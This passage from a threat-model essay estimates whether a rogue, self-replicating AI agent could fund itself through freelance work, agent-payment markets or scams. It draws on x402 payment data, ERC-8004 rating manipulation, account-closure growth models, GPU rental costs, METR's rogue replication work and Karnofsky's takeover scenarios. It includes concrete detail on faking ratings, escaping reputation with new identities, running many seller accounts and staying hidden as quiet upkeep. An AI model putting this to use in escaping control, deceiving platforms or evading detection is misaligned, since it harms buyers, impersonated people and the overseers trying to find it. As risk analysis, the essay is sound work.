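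The standard also has serious backers. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, developed it with the internet company Cloudflare, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. Coinbase opened a public directory of x402 services in April, according to Miller's *Coinbase Launches Agentic.Market to Enhance Machine-to-Machine Payments* (2026). The payments company Block joined the x402 Foundation in September, as PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026) reports.

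### How much buyers really pay

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. But according to FintecDaily, 87% of them were for 10 cents or less.

Estimates of total value vary widely. *Hardening x402* (2026) repeats an estimate of $600 million a year. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found only $52.7 million on three blockchains in the first 16 months.

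Much of that money never reached an independent seller. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced all 136.7 million x402 payments it identified on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. It followed the money into and out of each wallet to see whether the payments ever left the payer's own group.

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
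| --- | --- | --- |
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed group of wallets | 21% | 54% |
| To a wallet linked to the payer's | 64% | 17% |
| To a wallet with no known link to the payer's | 15% | 29% |

In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in two weeks. Ling and colleagues attribute this to public rankings that count payments and to some projects' use of such counts to promote their tokens. The payments cost the wallets' owners almost nothing because facilitators covered the network fees. Other early activity came from people paying to create new speculative tokens, which isn't demand for an agent's work.

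The $12.8 million in the table's last row is the best upper estimate of what independent sellers received, although some payments between linked wallets may be real sales on a platform that manages its users' wallets. Only $187,861 of the $12.8 million is known to have gone to services in Coinbase's public catalogue. Ling and colleagues couldn't identify who received the rest, and the recipients may include private businesses.

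Most sellers made almost nothing. The catalogue advertised 25,163 services on Base from 811 payment addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had received at least one payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96.

Other analysts also exclude much of the volume. Hodge counted $25.6 million after excluding self-payments, bulk payments and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million since May 2025. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* covers a 30-day period for which sources had reported $24 million. The blockchain showed $3 million, and $1.6 million remained after an analyst removed suspected fake trades.

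Hodge then estimated that AI agents made between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining purchases, and that they now spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. One freelance account that completes four median projects a week earns about $2,900 a month, so two to four such accounts would earn as much as all these agents spend. Hodge's estimate may be too low, because the tests classify an agent that repeatedly buys one service at one price as an ordinary script.

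A seller earns the same whether the buyer is an agent or a script, as long as the payment is genuine. Hodge's $25.6 million averages $1.6 million a month. An agent that won 1% of this would receive about $190,000 a year. On Upwork, 1% of client spending is about $39 million a year, or $31 million after the platform's share. Even if genuine x402 sales grew tenfold, they would equal only about 5% of Upwork's volume. Sales show little sign of that growth yet. The number of wallets paying on Base each month fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026, and Hodge's count of active agents rose in spring 2026 and then fell again.

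The agent-to-agent markets are small too. *Virtuals Got Robinhood's Traffic and Kept Almost None of It* reports that agents on Virtuals had earned about $4.5 million from 2.5 million jobs, an average of $1.80 per job. People traded more than $3,300 worth of tokens for every dollar the agents earned. The stock-list script would lose money at that average rate, because its computing cost $3.20.

Some of the Virtuals income may also be a subsidy. According to Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol?*, Virtuals began paying up to $1 million a month in February 2026 to agents that sell through ACP. Five months at the maximum rate would exceed everything the agents had earned. A subsidy can pay for computing, but it isn't legitimate income as defined here, because it doesn't come from a buyer. No published analysis seems to count ACP's independent buyers or measure the share of jobs that owners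 order from their own agents.

The index RNWY counts more than 359,000 jobs on Olas, nearly all on a blockchain where the typical fee is about one cent. At that fee, all the jobs together would have paid less than $4,000.

### What anonymity costs a seller

Prices are low partly because the services are small, but anonymity probably lowers them further. Suppose a working script is worth $200 to a buyer and a faulty one is worth nothing. If half of the sellers deliver faulty scripts and the buyer can't tell which, the buyer should pay at most $100. Good sellers with high costs then leave, the share of bad ones rises, and the price falls again. Escrow helps only if the evaluator notices the fault. A buyer risks very little by spending one cent on a database query, which may be one reason tiny purchases are so common on these markets.

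Buyers can instead rely on a seller's record, but a record disciplines the seller only if losing it hurts. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat once and start again under a new identity. In simplified form, honesty pays if

g < (V − V₀) + k + d

where g is the gain from cheating, V is the agent's expected future profit with its present record, V₀ is its expected profit after starting again, k is the direct cost of restarting, and d is any deposit it would lose.

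Suppose the shop pays $200 in advance, without escrow. If the agent's record is worth $150 in future profit and a new wallet costs nothing, the agent gains $50 by disappearing with the money. If it also had to forfeit a $60 deposit, it would lose $10 by disappearing.

Deposits also burden honest agents. An agent with 20 jobs under way would have $1,200 locked up and unavailable for computing. If the market also kept the deposit whenever a client rejected the work, an agent with an 80% acceptance rate would lose an average of $12 per job. Some markets already use deposits. Under the instructions in OpenSkillIndex's *claw-earn*, workers must put down a stake before they start and use the same wallet until the job ends. sami openlife found that tasks on Claw Earn also required a following or activity on social media, so buyers there also want a history from outside the market.

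### Ratings under ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is an attempt to give anonymous agents a record they can take from one market to another. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and has three public registers. One gives each agent an identity and links to a description of its services, another stores ratings, and the third is meant to hold independent checks of the agent's work.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the system on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. The register of independent checks was not yet in use. People had registered 173,473 agents, but only about 12,000 had a valid description that listed a service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study that also found many registrations and little activity.

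The ratings were even less reliable. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it without having bought anything, and an owner can get around the restriction by opening another wallet. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no proof of a payment or a task.

The standard also has no fixed scale, so a single rating can change an average by any amount. To move an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target of t, a cheat submits one rating of

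(n + 1) × t − n × m.

If an agent has ten ratings that average 50, a single rating of 490 raises the average to 90, and a single rating of −500 from a rival lowers it to zero. If the system limited ratings to 100, someone inflating the average would need 40 perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost about 11 cents at the median cost of $0.0027 per rating on Base.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by checking who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. The method may flag some honest reviewers, since strangers who use the same crypto exchange can share a first funder. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left.

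Under the standard, buyers are supposed to choose which reviewers to trust, but that requires a reliable list of reviewers, and none existed when Xiong and colleagues did their study. They recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence and tying ratings to real payments. The first two changes would keep a single extreme rating from skewing a score. Tying ratings to payments would raise the cost of faking a record, but perhaps not by much, because an agent can hire itself. One operator in Ling and colleagues' data moved $415,765 among linked wallets and got back all but $6,917, or 1.7%. At that rate, a fake $200 job would cost $3.33.

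Xiong and colleagues also suggest limiting the influence of each person or organisation rather than each wallet, using either funding links or verified identities. Verified identities would be harder to fake but would favour agents with known owners. A rogue agent would then need a person or company to vouch for it, as it does on Upwork.

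## How fast labour income could accumulate

Wherever an agent sells its work, its income grows at a speed set mainly by what one copy earns and what it costs to start another. Let m be a copy's net income per day and K the cost of adding a copy that can earn. If the agent spends all its profit on new copies, N copies pay for N × m ÷ K more each day. Their number then grows exponentially and doubles every

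0.69 × K ÷ m days,

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If a copy earns $10 a day and costs $1,000 to start, the doubling time is 69 days.

If platforms close a share c of the accounts each day, the growth rate falls from m ÷ K to m ÷ K − c. Exponential growth ends when the agent runs out of clients or accounts. Extra copies then earn nothing, and savings rise by roughly the same amount every year.

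An agent can finish a human freelancer's weekly workload in an afternoon, so one running program could serve several accounts. The number of accounts limits income more than computing power does, so a "copy" in this model means an agent with its own working seller account.

### Three cases from $10,000

The inputs are all assumptions, several of them carried over from the stock-list script:

- Adding a copy costs $1,000, so $10,000 pays for ten. About $580 of each $1,000 covers bids and computing during the 19 days before the first payment, and the rest goes on opening the account and getting its first reviews.
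- Each copy wins four contracts a week, and clients accept 80% of the work.
- The platform keeps 15% of the price. Each contract also costs $50 in bids and $3.20 in computing.
- Platforms close no accounts, and prices don't change.
- Receipts after platform fees can't exceed $40 million a year, about what 1% of spending on the three large freelance marketplaces would bring in.

Only the price of a script differs between the cases.

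| Price per script | Profit per contract | Profit per copy per week | Doubling time | What happens to the $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 | −$12.40 | −$50 | None | Gone within 20 weeks |
| $83.20 | $3.38 | $14 | About a year | About $340,000 after five years |
| $200 | $82.80 | $331 | 15 days | Reaches the ceiling in three and a half months, then about $24 million a year |

At $60, the agent runs out of money after about 800 contracts, even ignoring start-up costs, and growing makes it lose money faster.

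At $83.20, the price at which the shop's owner might as well use a public model, the group grows by 5.9% a month. If platforms closed 5% of accounts each month, the group would take about seven years to double instead of one, and if they closed 10%, it would shrink.

At $200, ten copies become about 1,400 after seven doublings and reach the $40 million ceiling. Bids and computing cost 39% of those receipts, which leaves $24 million a year. If every client waited out the full review period, the payment delays would lengthen the doubling time to about 23 days, and the group would reach the ceiling in a little over five months.

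This last result depends heavily on the $1,000 start-up cost, for which there is no good evidence. If a working account cost $10,000, the agent would begin with a single copy and need more than four years to reach the ceiling.

It also depends on opening 1,400 accounts in a few months without losing them, well above the 871 identities Oleksandr Didenko managed. Suppose platforms close 5% of accounts a month and one closure in 20 exposes the whole network, as in the earlier example of linked accounts. The group would then have about a 9% chance of reaching the ceiling without being exposed. On average it would make about $576,000 in profit before exposure, and would already have spent all of it on new accounts.

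### What the money would buy

A rogue agent might want to run its own model so that no AI company could cut it off. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 at about 500 gigabytes in compressed form. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, could just hold it.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median advertised rent for an H100 at $3.92 an hour in November. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a lower figure, $2.74, for what customers paid in mid-October. At these prices, the server costs between $526 and $753 a day. Ten copies selling $200 scripts would make $491 a day before computing costs, so even the large-margin group couldn't afford its own server at first. Its $10,000 would cover the rent for 13 to 19 days, and the first payments from clients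 might take 19 days to arrive.

An AI agent would probably start by buying access to someone else's model, which is much cheaper than running one itself, although the provider can block it. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, describes agents that run on the open-source program OpenClaw. About 50 kilobytes of text files make each agent distinct, so it can copy itself to a new server in about a second and call any model it can pay for.

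Computing power isn't always available to those who can pay for it, either. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. The shortage seems to have eased since then. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

Running thousands of copies around the clock costs more, and the cost depends on how much text each copy has to keep in context. Epoch AI estimated how fast Nvidia's 3.4 million newest chips could run Kimi K2.6. With 128,000 tokens of job history per request, they could generate 500 million tokens a second in total, or 147 per chip. That is enough for about four agents per chip, each generating 35 tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of history, a chip could serve about 50 agents. Sarı's median rent for one of these chips, the B200,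 is $7.99 an hour, so an agent costs about $1.90 an hour with the longer history and about 16 cents an hour with the shorter one.

| What the group might want | Cost | Time to earn it at $24 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One server with eight H100s | $190,000 to $275,000 a year | 3 to 4 days |
| 1,000 agents with shorter histories | $1.4 million a year | 3 weeks |
| 1,000 agents with long histories | $17 million a year | 8 months |
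| A frontier training run | $300 million (assumed) | 12 years |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion to build | About 1,600 years |

The small-margin group would need about five years to afford even the first row. By then it would have about 340 copies making roughly $240,000 a year between them.

The training figure is a rough middle value. Using Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. A 2024 study by Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and the group would need about 41 years to earn $1 billion. Some good models have cost much less. According to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A rogue group can download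 an open-weight model for free, so it would pay for training only to get a better one.

The final training run is also a small part of the expense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to final training runs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the source of the data centre figure, also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends the group's yearly $24 million in under six hours.

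### METR's estimate and the case for scams

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, the evaluation group that first tested GPT-4 for these abilities, considered a criminal source of larger sums. This was business email compromise, a scam in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks a company to send a payment. METR estimated that rogue agents with 5% of that market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It saw no decisive barrier to such agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people.

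If "hundreds of millions" means $200 million a year, that is about eight times what the large-margin group makes at its ceiling, and it would pay for the $300 million training run in 18 months. To match it, a group selling honest work would need a sizeable share of all Upwork spending.

Two of the limits on labour income don't apply to scams. The scammer needs no reviews, because the victim believes he is paying somebody he already knows. AI companies don't sell a scamming service, so they can't drive the price down as they do for scripts. In the growth model, scams have a larger m and may have lower start-up costs.

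The closure rate is higher too, because victims complain. Banks can then freeze the money, and police can trace the accounts that received it. Other criminals can use the same AI models, so 5% of the market might not be easy to take. METR calculated what agents would earn with that share and did not forecast that they would win it.

METR's more recent work concentrates on AI agents inside the companies that build them. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that such agents start running without permission. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, but did much worse at tasks that need strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of adversaries. A rogue agent selling scripts would need both sets of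 skills, because it would have to hide its identity to keep its account open as well as write the code it is paid for.

### The argument that labour is slow

People who expect slow growth can accept that the agent does good work at full price. They argue that the agent can't use its profit to buy more accounts at a fixed cost, because each account needs an identity that passes the platform's checks and a record that clients trust.

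In the growth model, income can grow slowly even when every job is very profitable. Suppose the agent sells scripts for $200 but can open only one new account a week, however much money it has. If platforms close 5% of its accounts each month, the number of accounts levels off at about 87. The agent then makes about $1.4 million a year after paying for replacements, instead of $24 million.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls five to ten times a year, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at 13 times. This hardly lowers the agent's costs on a script, which are mostly for bids, but it makes the public model cheaper for the client. An agent that charged a fixed percentage above its computing cost would have to sell at least five times as much work after a year to make the same profit.

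The trials with real accounts also support this conclusion, since nearly all of those agents would belong in the losing case. But the trials lasted only days or weeks, and most used weaker models than the best now on sale. The argument would fail if agents could earn much more per account. One bounty hunter says he made $38,000 a week. If that is true, he earned as much through a single identity as 115 of the script-selling copies would.

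Slow growth can still pay for many agents. With $1.4 million a year, the group could run about 1,000 around the clock if their job histories were short.

### The argument that labour is fast

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines a much more capable AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 a second, so the training hardware could instead run about 300 million copies for a year. Those copies could earn money to rent or buy hardware for more copies, and their number could reach the billions. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) discusses the same idea as an AI "population explosion."

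Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on freelance platforms. The AI copies he describes might trade in financial markets, do research or produce valuable inventions, so neither the $40 million ceiling nor the number of seller accounts would necessarily limit their income.

Suppose a copy earns $10,000 a month, pays $1.90 an hour for computing and can start another copy by paying one month's computing rent in advance, about $1,390. Each copy then makes a profit of roughly $283 a day, and under the growth model's assumptions the number of copies doubles in less than four days. At that rate, the supply of chips or jobs would soon limit growth.

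Even the script sellers would reach such limits if they kept doubling every 15 days. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents on frontier models at once. Ten copies doubling at that rate would pass the lower figure in less than 11 months. New computing capacity doubles only about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a group that grows faster must take a growing share of the world's chips from other buyers.

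The wage assumption is weaker, because if a rogue group can run millions of copies as good as skilled workers, AI companies can probably run many more, and employers will hire those. Epoch AI argues that AI able to replace people in every task could push wages below what a person needs to live. If the wage fell to $2 an hour while computing cost $1.90 an hour, each copy would make a profit of $2.40 a day. The doubling time would rise from under four days to about 13 months, which is slower growth than that of computing.

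Karnofsky considers a world where this competition is missing because people allow human-level AI to use only a tiny part of the available computing. He quotes Carl Shulman's description of it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A rogue copy there could sell scarce skills at human prices and rent hardware that nobody else uses for AI, so its labour income could grow very fast. Conditions in 2026 are different because companies sell their best public models to anyone who pays and compete for chips to run them. A group with a much better model than any on sale would come closest to Karnofsky's scenario while its lead lasted.

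### Labour as quiet upkeep

An agent could be a problem even if it grows slowly. It might take honest jobs only to stay running, and use the rest of its time for something else. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent that does no visible harm would be hard to notice, since from outside it looks like any other web service that calls a language model. The essay adds that agents can work for much less than people and that some hosting is free.

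Karnofsky describes similar behaviour on a larger scale. In one of his scenarios, hostile AI systems mostly behave themselves while they wait for an opportunity, and they multiply because people find them useful. But people pay for most of that growth, so the AI systems don't have to find their own clients.

The growth model is most favourable to labour income when an agent has only one or two accounts. One copy selling $200 scripts makes $331 a week, and an agent with a long job history costs about $319 a week to run continuously, so a single good account could keep one agent running. If platforms close 5% of accounts a month, an account lasts 20 months on average, and saving $50 a month would pay for its replacement. With so few accounts, there is also little risk that one closure will help a platform find many others.

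At the small margin, the same account makes only $13.50 a week, which pays for about seven hours of running time. That might be enough for an agent that runs only while it works, but not for one that does much else. A few rejected scripts in a month could leave the agent unable to pay for its server, and once stopped, it can't look for new work unless somebody restarts it.

An agent can also attract scrutiny when its work is honest and every client is happy. A person whose identity it used may get a tax demand, and the platform may ask for a video call. The agent has to handle such problems for years without a serious mistake, and METR found agents weak at this kind of judgment and concealment.
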